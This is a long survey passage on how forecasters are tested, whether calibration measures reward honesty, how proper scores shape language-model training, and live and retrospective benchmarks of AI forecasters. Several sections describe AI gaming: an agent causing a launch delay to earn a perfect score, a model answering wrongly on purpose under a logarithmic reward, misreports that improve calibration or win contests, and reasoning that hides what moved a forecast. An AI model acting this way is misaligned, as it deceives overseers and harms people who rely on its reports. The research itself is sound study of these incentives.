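In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) use calibration instead of likelihood. Each forecaster gives a probability range, such as 70% to 80%, and the tester checks how often the event happens for each combination of ranges. If A keeps saying 70% to 80% in the same rounds where B says 50% to 60%, at least one of them fails, because the frequency cannot fall in both ranges. An informed forecaster passes this "cross-calibration" test with probability 1, whatever the others do. An uninformed forecaster tested alongside an informed one fails under all but a topologically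 small set of true laws. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, this one has no fixed limit on the number of rounds needed.

Cross-calibration can expose ignorance even when nobody is informed. In a strict version, where the forecast ranges do not share boundaries, any two uninformed forecasters have no chance of passing together, except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences. The strict version can also reject an informed forecaster. If the true chance of rain rises towards 10% without reaching it, the forecaster correctly names the range below 10%, but the frequency of rain may converge to exactly 10%, which belongs to the next range.

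### When every candidate is a similar AI model

Feinberg and Stewart assume that uninformed forecasters make their random choices independently. If the forecasters coordinate, they can act as one and all pass the test. Feinberg and Stewart also note that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test offers no protection when every forecaster is uninformed.

These assumptions matter for AI systems, although the papers do not discuss such systems. Identical copies of a model, run with the same settings and information, give the same forecasts. With any number of copies, the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1, and the cross-calibration test reduces to an ordinary calibration test, which an ignorant forecaster can pass.

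Different models trained on much the same text may share many errors without coordinating. A likelihood comparison will still rank them, but the top-ranked model may only be the least wrong of an uninformed group. Close agreement is also hard to interpret, because the models may have learned the same facts or the same mistakes.

A better comparison includes a forecaster with a different source of information, such as a human specialist or a statistical model built for the subject. The tester should collect all forecasts for a round before revealing any, so that an uninformed forecaster cannot copy an informed one. The theorems still provide no guarantee if the added forecaster is also uninformed.

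### Restricting the possible laws

A tester with only one forecaster can compare it with a fixed benchmark. But if the forecaster may announce any probability law, it can beat the benchmark over n yes-or-no rounds with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In Pomatto's example, it does this by ruling out one sequence of outcomes at random and scaling up the benchmark's probabilities for the rest.

The trick fails if the tester accepts only certain probability laws. Suppose everyone agrees that the outcomes are tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. No bias gives a single sequence zero probability while preserving the relative probabilities of the others. The forecaster must announce a bias, and the tester can compare it with a learner who gives heads a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r heads in n tosses. The forecaster passes if the announced bias gives the observed sequence a higher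 probability than the learner did.

Over 100 tosses, the learner gives each number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101. A forecaster who announces 70% beats the learner if 61 to 79 tosses land heads. If 70% is the true bias, this happens about 96% of the time.

An ignorant forecaster can choose the bias it announces at random, but no announced bias beats the learner on more than 21 of the 101 possible counts of heads in 100 tosses. If the true bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, all the counts are equally likely, so the forecaster passes at most 21% of the time. Its chance of passing must therefore be at most 21% for at least one true bias. With 10,000 tosses, this limit falls to about 3%, while a forecaster who correctly says 70% passes about 99.7% of the time.

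Pomatto proves exactly when such a test exists. Let Λ be the set of laws that the tester allows. The tester chooses weights μ for these laws and averages them into a single law Q. The distance between two laws, ‖Q − P‖, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The set is testable if and only if, for every ε above zero, some choice of weights gives

‖Q − P‖ ≥ 1 − ε for every P in Λ.

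The weights may also include laws that are limits of laws in Λ. In the coin example, a 70% coin gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of exactly 70%, and the average over all biases gives it probability 0, so the distance is 1. If the tester allows every law, the average is itself an allowed law, at distance 0 from itself. The forecaster can announce it, so the condition fails, as the impossibility theorem implies.

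The set of Markov laws, under which tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's weather, is testable. A set is untestable if all its laws lie close to one baseline, by a standard measure of how hard laws are to tell apart. Any average of those laws is also close to the baseline, so an ignorant forecaster can announce the baseline and keep some chance of passing whichever of the laws is true. Shrinking a testable set can make it untestable. For example, if only two coins are possible, a forecaster who picks one at random is right half the time.

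Pomatto shows that, for a given record length and a given chance of accepting informed forecasters, some likelihood-ratio test is at least as hard for an ignorant forecaster to pass as any other test. Such a test can also deter ignorant forecasters from applying. Suppose a forecaster gains $100 for passing the 100-toss test and loses $100 for failing it. A forecaster who knows that the bias is 70% expects to gain about $93. An ignorant forecaster who judges the offer by the worst possible bias expects to lose at least $58, so it declines.

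Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* that the threat of refutation can distinguish experts from non-experts if the experts can refine what they know by acquiring more information.

Restricting the laws is risky because the restriction may be wrong. If the coin's bias drifts over time, the tester will reject a forecaster who says so before the first toss. A larger set of laws reduces this risk, but it has to remain testable. Such a restriction is natural for a coin but much harder to defend for a mixed list of questions about wars, elections and technology.

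### Using the tester's own beliefs

Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, lets the tester be unsure which law is true but requires her to say how likely she finds each one. From these beliefs she makes her own forecasts and updates them after every outcome. The forecaster passes if it meets two conditions:

1. The likelihood ratio between its forecasts and the tester's eventually stays above 1.
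2. The squared differences between their forecasts add up to infinity.

Without the second condition, a forecaster could make risky forecasts until it was ahead of the tester, then keep its lead by copying her forecasts forever. With the condition, the tester assigns zero probability to an uninformed forecaster passing. An informed forecaster passes unless the tester's own forecasts converge quickly to the truth, in which case she has little need for the forecaster's help.

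The test can take a very long time to reach a verdict. If the tester starts with no idea of a coin's bias, her squared error after t tosses averages about b(1 − b)/t, where b is the true bias. These errors add up to infinity, so an informed forecaster will eventually pass, but for a fair coin their expected total after a million tosses is only about 3.

Stewart also shows that the set of laws under which an informed forecaster might fail is topologically small, whatever the tester believes. This gives informed forecasters some protection if the tester's beliefs are mistaken, but the guarantee against ignorant forecasters still depends on those beliefs.

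| Assumption | Test | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster hands over its whole theory in advance | Category tests (Dekel and Feinberg; Olszewski and Sandroni) | The truth passes, and every ignorant strategy fails on some sequences | Needs forecasts for every history; no limit on the time to exposure |
| The forecaster's computing power is limited | Factoring and PSPACE tests (Fortnow and Vohra) | Passing ignorantly requires solving very hard problems | Exposes ignorance only if outcomes encode such problems |
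| One of two forecasters is informed | Likelihood ratio (Al-Najjar and Weinstein) | The informed one wins, or the two forecast nearly alike | Picks a winner even if neither is informed |
| One of several forecasters is informed, or the uninformed ones do not coordinate | Cross-calibration (Feinberg and Stewart) | Uninformed forecasters fail beside an informed one; in the strict version, no two pass together, with small exceptions | No fixed time limit; the strict version can reject informed forecasters |
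| The true law belongs to a known, testable set | Likelihood ratio against an average law (Pomatto) | Informed forecasters pass, and every ignorant strategy fails under some law in the set | Rejects a correct forecaster if the true law lies outside the set |
| The tester can state how likely each law is | Likelihood ratio with a required difference (Stewart) | Uninformed forecasters have no chance of passing, by the tester's beliefs | The verdict comes only in the limit and depends on those beliefs |

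## Whether calibration measures reward honest reports

Even an ignorant forecaster can look calibrated by choosing forecasts that offset its past errors. An informed forecaster has to misreport what it knows to do this, so a judge who rewards calibration may be rewarding dishonesty.

### How a false report improves calibration

In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) show that ECE can reward dishonest reports. In their example, a forecaster faces 300 yes-or-no questions in three blocks of 100. The first block is about fair coin flips, the second about events that cannot happen, and the third about events that are certain to happen. The forecaster knows this, so its honest reports are 50%, then 0%, then 100%.

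Suppose 55 of the 100 flips land heads. The honest forecaster's only calibration error is the five-percentage-point gap on its 50% forecasts, which make up a third of the record, so its ECE is 0.0167. A dishonest forecaster waits to see the flips, then also says 50% on ten of the impossible events. Exactly 55 of the 110 events it gave 50% happened, so its ECE is zero.

| | Honest | Says 50% on ten impossible events |
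|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0167 | 0 |
| Calibration part of Brier score | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Refinement part of Brier score | 0.0825 | 0.0917 |
| Brier score | 0.0833 | 0.0917 |

If there are too few heads, the forecaster can instead say 50% for some of the events that are certain to happen, so it can always bring its ECE to zero. This leaves the audience worse off, because they hear 50% for events whose outcomes the forecaster already knows. The Brier score penalizes this, but ECE does not.

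*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) shows that misreporting can also lower calibration error on any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. An honest forecaster's cumulative smooth calibration error grows like √T over T rounds, but a forecaster who misreports can keep it to a power of log T.

### Truthful, complete and sound

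Haghtalab and colleagues ask for three properties in a calibration measure:

- **Truthful:** a forecaster who knows the chance of each event, given the outcomes so far, gets the lowest expected error by reporting it.
- **Complete:** if the forecasts are right, the average error per round shrinks to zero as the record grows.
- **Sound:** if the forecasts are systematically wrong, the average error stays above some positive level.

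Truthfulness alone is worth nothing, because a measure that gives everyone a score of zero is truthful.

The Brier score is sound, and it is truthful because it is a proper scoring rule, but it is not complete. Someone who correctly says 50% for every toss of a fair coin has a Brier score of 0.25 however long the record becomes. Someone who says 10% for events that happen 5% of the time is miscalibrated but has an expected score of only 0.05. The Brier score therefore does not measure calibration alone. ECE and the smooth calibration error are complete and sound but not truthful.

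### Scoring a random half of the record

Haghtalab and colleagues designed a measure that limits the reward for correcting past errors. A fair coin flip determines whether each round counts. The judge computes the cumulative smooth calibration error on the rounds that count, then averages the result over every possible selection.

In the three-block record, the smooth error is 5 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the dishonest one. With random selection, the errors are about 2.9 and 2.1. The dishonest forecaster has balanced its 110 forecasts of 50%, but a random half of them will usually be out of balance, and it can't balance every possible half at once.

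Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this measure is approximately truthful, meaning that the expected error from honest reporting is never more than a constant multiple of the lowest possible. The measure is also complete and sound. But it can still reward lying, since the dishonest strategy in the example cuts the expected error by about a quarter, averaged over all results of the coin flips.

A low error on this measure does not show that a forecaster knows anything either. A forecaster who knows nothing can keep its cumulative error to order √T against any adversary. Haghtalab and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes good calibration achievable on every sequence.

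*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* applies random selection to a measure that also protects people who act on the forecasts. For independent events, honesty is again optimal up to a constant factor. But any complete measure that offers this protection must be discontinuous, so a tiny change in a forecast can change the error abruptly.

### When every forecast comes before any answer

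The dishonest forecaster in the three-block example needs to see the coin flips before it lies. If it must submit all its forecasts first, it can't adjust to the outcomes, but it can still gain by hiding what it knows. Suppose two independent events have chances of 40% and 60%. Honest forecasts put each event in its own group, where the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%. Forecasting 50% for both puts them in one group, and if exactly one event happens, the observed frequency matches the forecast.

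Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases the expected calibration error (ECE), the smooth calibration error or the calibration distance, whatever the outcomes.

Their own measure removes the reward. It works as follows:

1. Pick a boundary at random between 0% and 100%, and split the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
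2. In each part, add up the differences between forecast and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all boundaries.

To see why honesty is optimal, let r be the reported probabilities and p the true ones. If the outcomes are independent, the expected squared total in each part is

(Σ(r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

The right-hand sum is the contribution of luck. Its total over the two parts includes every question once, wherever the boundary falls, so a forecaster can't reduce it by changing the reports. The left-hand term is zero for an honest forecaster. After we divide by T², the contribution of luck is at most 1/(4T), which shrinks to zero as T grows, so the measure is complete. Hartline and colleagues show that the measure is also sound.

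The table gives the expected errors for the two events with chances of 40% and 60%.

| Reports | ECE | Two-part measure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% (honest) | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Under ECE, even the forecaster who says 60% for both questions, which is too high on average, beats the honest one. Under the two-part measure, that forecaster loses to the honest one, while the forecaster who says 50% twice ties with it because the ten-point errors cancel exactly. On questions drawn at random, the errors would not cancel reliably, and Hartline and colleagues prove that the honest report is then the only optimal one.

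This measure suits tests in which an AI system gets all the questions on one date, as in Wang and colleagues' July 2026 test, but only if the outcomes are independent. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance and must have the same outcome. Honest reports then have an expected error of 0.25. Reporting 40% for one and 60% for the other reduces it to about 0.23, because the boundary sometimes falls between the two reports, and the gaps between report and outcome are then not added together. The outcomes in the July test were probably correlated, so the guarantee would not strictly hold.

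It also does not hold when answers arrive between forecasts. In the three-block record, the honest forecaster's two-part error is 25/300², or about 0.0003, and the dishonest forecaster's is zero.

### Why no sequential measure is exactly truthful

In August 2026 Gokul and colleagues proved that no measure is exactly truthful, complete and sound when answers come one at a time, even if all the outcomes are independent.

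The idea is easiest to follow for a measure that ignores the order of the rounds. Suppose there are 20 questions. The first ten each ask whether a fair coin will land heads, and the last ten are about events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten flips land tails. If they do, an honest forecaster will have said 50% for ten events that didn't happen, and will then say 100% for ten that do. Its 50% forecasts will look badly calibrated, even though 50% was the correct probability for each flip.

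A dishonest forecaster reports truthfully unless the first ten outcomes are all no. In that case, it keeps saying 50% for the ten events that are certain to happen. Its record then looks perfectly calibrated, because ten of the twenty events it gave a 50% chance happened. If the record is long enough, a measure that distinguishes calibrated records from miscalibrated ones must give this record a lower error than the honest forecaster's. The two forecasters do equally well on every other sequence of outcomes, so the dishonest one has a lower expected error.

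For measures that depend on order, the proof compares two sources of forecasts and outcomes. In both, yes and no are equally likely. The calibrated source always forecasts 50%. The miscalibrated source forecasts 100% when the outcome is yes and 50% when it is no, so its forecasts of 50% are always followed by a no.

1. Take a record drawn entirely from the calibrated source, and switch its rounds to the miscalibrated source one at a time, starting with the first. A complete and sound measure gives a higher expected error at the end than at the beginning, if the record is long enough, so at least one switch must raise it.
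2. That switch matters only if the round's outcome is yes, when it changes the forecast from 50% to 100%. There must therefore be some history of earlier rounds after which a forecast of 50% before a yes has a lower expected error than a forecast of 100%.
3. Now construct a series of independent events. For the earlier rounds, the true chances are the forecasts in that history. The event in the chosen round is certain, and all later events are fair coin flips.
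4. An honest forecaster says 100% in the chosen round. A forecaster who says 50% there, but only after that particular history, has a lower expected error.

The gain from this lie can be tiny because the history may be very rare. Gokul and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the best lie gains at least 2^(2−T)/T times the difference in expected error between the two sources. For 20 rounds, this lower bound is about two ten-millionths of the difference.

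They also show that exact truthfulness limits how well a measure can separate correct forecasts from incorrect ones. Suppose every event has a 75% chance of happening. If a measure is exactly truthful for both independent and dependent outcomes, the expected error of a forecaster who correctly says 75% every time must be at least a third of the expected error of one who always says 50%. The correct forecaster's error therefore can't shrink to zero unless the other's does too.

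Pahan Dewasurendra independently reached related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts. Gokul and colleagues explain that these results require honesty to be optimal even when the outcomes depend on one another, while their own main theorem requires it only when the outcomes are independent.

### Removing almost all of the incentive

Since a lie can have such a small advantage, the practical question is how close to truthful a measure can be. Gokul and colleagues start with a complete and sound measure, such as the smooth calibration error. Let C be its average error per round and B the Brier score. The repaired measure is

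max(C − τ, 0) + λB,

where the threshold τ and the weight λ are small numbers that shrink to zero as the record grows.

The threshold excludes errors of the size that luck usually produces, so an honest forecaster nearly always scores zero on the first part, and a dishonest one can gain almost nothing by correcting for bad luck. The Brier term makes that gain small relative to the total error. Let V be the average of p(1 − p) over the rounds, which is the lowest Brier score anyone can expect. Every forecaster's expected error is at least λV. An honest forecaster's is at most (η + λ)V, where η is a bound on how much bad luck exceeds the threshold. An honest forecaster's expected error is therefore at most 1 + η/λ times the lowest possible.

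With the right choice of τ and λ, the relative gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows. Gokul and colleagues give an explicit bound for a related measure, the kernel calibration error, which pools errors more heavily the closer their forecasts are. With 10,000 forecasts and both τ and λ set to 0.1, lying can reduce the expected error by less than two parts in 100 million. With 1,000 forecasts and both set to 0.2, the gain is at most about 0.9%.

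The threshold also hides real miscalibration. If a forecaster always says 80% and 72% of the events happen, its kernel calibration error is 0.08. A threshold of 0.1 would remove that error, and only the small Brier term would penalize the forecaster. A tester with a few hundred questions has to choose between a measure that misses moderate miscalibration and one that rewards some dishonesty.

### Where proper scores fail too

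A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster aims to minimize its expected penalty. A prize for the best score changes that aim. Suppose ten AI models all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the lowest Brier score wins, with ties broken by lot. If all ten are honest, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 61% instead, it wins outright whenever the event happens, which raises its chance of winning to 60% and adds only 0.0001 to its expected Brier score.

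Asking more questions reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. With ten independent events of this kind, a model that says 61% for every event wins if at least seven happen, which has a probability of 38%. Public leaderboards can create the same incentive, as can a developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one that ranks first.

An organizer can restore honesty by making each model's chance of winning depend linearly on its Brier score. With N models, for example, the chance could be

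(1 + average score of the others − own score)/N.

The models' chances of winning always add up to 1, and each model maximizes its chance by minimizing its expected Brier score. But the outcome is almost random. A model that scores 0.15 against nine rivals that average 0.20 wins only 10.5% of the time, compared with 10% if the winner were picked at random.

The Brier score can also reward a forecaster for influencing the event. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero, a perfect score, at 0% or 100%. An AI agent that gives a product launch a 50% chance of happening on time, but is able to delay it, can therefore expect a perfect score by causing the delay and forecasting 0%. Every probability it reports is honest, but the score rewards the interference, much as it would reward a forecast that makes a bank fail.

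A language model that states its confidence in its own answer has a mild form of this power, because it chooses the answer. Under the Brier score alone, it could give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected total is

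p − p(1 − p) = p².

This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work in the same way. Suppose a correct answer adds a reward of 1. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence has an expected total of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

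### Training language models on proper scores

Developers now use proper scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make its higher-scoring outputs more likely. The usual reward for question answering is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which doesn't reward a model for expressing uncertainty. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Training on correctness alone produced an ECE of 0.37. Adding a Brier term to the reward cut the ECE to 0.03 and left accuracy about the same (62.1% with the term, 63.0% without).

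The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the model trained with the Brier term had an average ECE of 0.21. That was still poor, though much better than the 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone and the 0.40 for the original model.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scores as rewards for forecasts of real events. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions about news events, giving it only articles published before each forecast date, and tested it on 965 others. Ranking here means the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

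| Reward used in training | Brier score | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), emphasizes low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), emphasizes the middle | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved both calibration and ranking, so the models did more than rescale their old forecasts. The small differences among the first four rewards may be due to chance, since the main comparison used one training run for each. A plausible reason for the weak calibration under Beta(8,8) is that a small misreport near 10% reduces the expected reward by less than a thousandth as much as the same misreport near 50%, and only 28.5% of the test events happened. A proper score makes honesty optimal, but it may give models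 very little incentive to be honest in the range where most of the forecasts lie.

The training algorithm can also undo the property. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division pushes models towards overconfidence and that removing it restores calibration.

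Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that the algorithm rewards instead of the honest one. They divide each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's answers would receive under that outcome, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the evidence supports 80%, and half of the model's answers are 75% and half are 85%. Under the Brier score, the standard deviation is 0.02 if the event happens and 0.08 if it does not. The weights are 0.8/0.02 = 40 and 0.2/0.08 = 2.5, so training pulls the model towards 40/42.5, or 94%, and this target rises as the model's answers rise.

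Ye and colleagues left out the division when they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model that searches a dated news archive before forecasting. On questions with several possible answers, its Brier score, summed over the answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. In their comparisons, restoring the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer with the highest probability was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the decline.

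They also split a forecaster's avoidable penalty into two gaps. Suppose the whole archive supports 90%, the articles the model read support 70%, and the model reports 60%. Under the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, the information gap is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The reporting gap compares the forecast with what the articles support, which may differ from what the model believes. Closing this gap makes the model more accurate, but does not by itself show that the model was insincere.

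Single outcomes give a noisy training signal, because a forecast of 17% for rolling a six is right but never gets the maximum reward. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this matters with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as a percentage chance and rewarded the model according to one random draw. One run produced results closer to those of a model trained on the exact answers, while another produced results closer to those of a model rewarded only for using the required format.

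Levy therefore used prices from the prediction market Polymarket as targets for real events. This reduces the noise but rewards the model for matching the market rather than reporting its own forecast. If the market price implies 60% and the model has evidence for 80%, it gets the best reward by reporting 60%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model rewarded on single outcomes may instead learn reasoning that makes whatever happened look inevitable.

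*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on the Brier score as real events resolve. After eight days of training, accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions had generally improved.

### Knowledge that does not reach the forecast

The proof that a score is proper refers to the forecaster's own probability. Training a language model on such a score can affect that probability only through whatever internal processes produce the stated number. Training rewards changes that improve the number's score, and the model may represent other relevant information that never affects the number.

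*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* offers some evidence that a model's internal activity can contain information missing from its stated confidence. For the forecasting model EF-8B, probes of internal activity improved calibration but not ranking, and simply rescaling the model's stated probabilities could explain that. The results for GLM-4.5-Air, which had no forecasting training, are stronger evidence. A probe ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's stated confidence. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded cases in which the model had written a probability while reasoning.

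Calibration training may narrow this gap without closing it. In the same work, the researchers compared probes of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with the best confidence estimate from the model's output on competition mathematics. Before training, the ranking figures were 0.89 for the probe and 0.75 for the output. After training that rewarded calibrated confidence, they were 0.93 and 0.87. The probe was trained on thousands of marked answers, so part of its advantage may come from learning which problems the model tends to get wrong, rather than from detecting a belief that the model does not report.

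A good score also doesn't show whether the model's explanation of its forecast is honest. The researchers removed news articles from EF-8B's prompts one at a time and found 460 cases in which the forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of them, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A proper score rewards a forecast equally whether or not the reasoning mentions the article that influenced it.

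## What live tests of AI forecasters have found

A good score is evidence of foresight only if the forecaster could not have known the answer. In a live test, the forecaster commits to a probability before the outcome is known, so researchers have to wait for results. In a retrospective test, also called pastcasting, researchers get results at once by asking about events that are already settled. They try to limit the forecaster to what people knew on some earlier date, but an AI system may still get the answers from its training data, its search results or the choice of questions.

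### Forecasts fixed before the outcome

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, tested four AI models on live forecasts. About 24 hours before each of the tournament's 104 matches, the models searched the web and gave probabilities for a win by each team and for a draw. The matches hadn't been played yet, so the models couldn't have read the results.

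ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, works the same way on a larger scale. Each round has 500 questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known. Half are market questions, taken from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and half are dataset questions about data series such as share prices. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs live tournaments for people and for AI systems, which it calls bots.

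Readers of such tests still have to trust the organizers to have recorded the forecasts on time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, remove this need with a cryptographic protocol:

1. Before the deadline, each agent combines its forecasts with a secret random number and computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if any input changes. It publishes the hash on a blockchain.
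2. After the deadline, the agent reveals its forecasts and the secret number.
3. A program recomputes the hash and accepts the forecasts only if it matches the published one.

An agent can't change its forecasts after publishing the hash, and its rivals can't copy them before the deadline. But anyone may enter, so a developer could run many agents and advertise the luckiest. The leaderboard Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published comes from a simulation, so it isn't evidence about real models.

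### How answers leak into retrospective tests

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that answers can leak into tests in many ways, and that even results from a test without leaks may not carry over to real forecasting.

The most obvious way for answers to reach a model is through its training data. Researchers usually guard against this by relying on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data should contain nothing. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models without search tools on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. They treated every question settled on or after 30 June 2025 as new to all the models. But by the dates they list, three of the four Claude models had later cutoffs, the latest in January 2026, so their training data may have included some of the answers.

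Search is harder to control. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much it reveals about outcomes. They saved what commercial search services returned while questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions, using filters meant to exclude later pages. An AI judge that knew the outcomes then checked whether the results gave away the answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the results to make forecasts.

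| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results nearly gave away | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved while the question was open (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Repeated later with a date filter (Serper) | 43% | 0.194 |
| Repeated later with a date filter (Tavily) | 60% | 0.137 |
| Repeated later with a date filter (Exa) | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the top row is mostly outcomes that were already settled in practice and mistakes by the judge. The filters failed for several reasons. A match preview can be updated with the result but keep its old date. Exa's filter also let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. Even an unchanged page can leak information about the outcome, since today's search engines may rank it highly because of what happened later.

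The choice of questions can give answers away too. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects settled questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" Nearly all the answers will be yes, because most questions whose answer is no cannot be settled until 2030. Questions written from news reports can also reveal their answers. Wang and colleagues cite one such collection, OpenForesight, in which over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer until its creators edited them.

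### How the 2026 benchmarks limit leakage

*ForecastGym* tests models only on saved search results. Its first batch of 150 questions opened on 14 September 2026, and Tao and colleagues ran new searches every two days until shortly before each event. Once the outcomes were known, each model read the saved results in their original order and gave a forecast for each date. The four main models were all released before the batch opened. Because these models and the evidence both predate the outcomes, the test is nearly as good as a live one.

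Wang and colleagues instead built their test after the fact, with 1 July 2026 as the forecast date. Their agents could search the live web and an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date. A separate AI reviewer, which did not see the questions, checked the web pages and withheld 16% of them. With only the archive, which cannot contain later news, the agents still improved about four fifths as much as they did with both sources. Leaks through search therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

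Leaks through training are harder to rule out, because most of the models came out after 1 July. Wang and colleagues report that all the training cutoffs were before that date and that, without search, the best model had a Brier score of about 0.20, only somewhat better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This makes it unlikely that any model knew most of the outcomes, but a model could have known a few.

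Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, also made their forecasts retrospectively. They gave the models no search tools and used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's cutoff.

| Test | Forecast made before the outcome? | Protection against leaks | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup (Ding and colleagues) | Yes | Not needed | None from leaks |
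| ForecastBench and Metaculus | Yes | Not needed | None from leaks |
| *ForecastGym* (Tao and colleagues) | No | Saved search results; models released before the questions opened | Very small |
| 1 July test (Wang and colleagues) | No | Archive, screened web pages, training cutoffs | Missed pages; wrong cutoffs |
| Hybrid forecasts (Tiwari and colleagues) | No | No search; 31-day gap after the cutoff | Wrong cutoffs |
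| Question-only test (Li and colleagues) | No | No search; one date boundary for all models | Three Claude cutoffs fall after the boundary |

### AI forecasters against expert humans

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. An early claim that AI had caught up with them relied on a retrospective test. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on settled ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast. Its live test covered only 64 markets and compared the system with market prices rather than superforecasters.

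In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and depend less on looking up past data. In a preliminary ranking on dataset questions alone, 17 AI submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

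The superforecasters in this comparison gave their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it has planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

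To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from theirs on each question. A pseudonymous analyst gives the figures as of 11 August in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). On the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, an advantage of 0.0173 for the superforecasters. Cassi's advantage over the market on its own questions was 0.0220. The 95% intervals, 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters and 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi, overlap almost entirely.

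Metaculus offers a more direct comparison because its professionals and bots compete over the same period. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

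The test found no clear difference between the two teams (p = 0.935). They could still differ by more than 0.26 points, since scores vary a lot from question to question. Even so, the change since 2025 is large.

Bots do better in other rankings. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. "Equal" has better support than "beat", because a high place in a large tournament depends partly on luck and a contest for first place can reward exaggerated forecasts.

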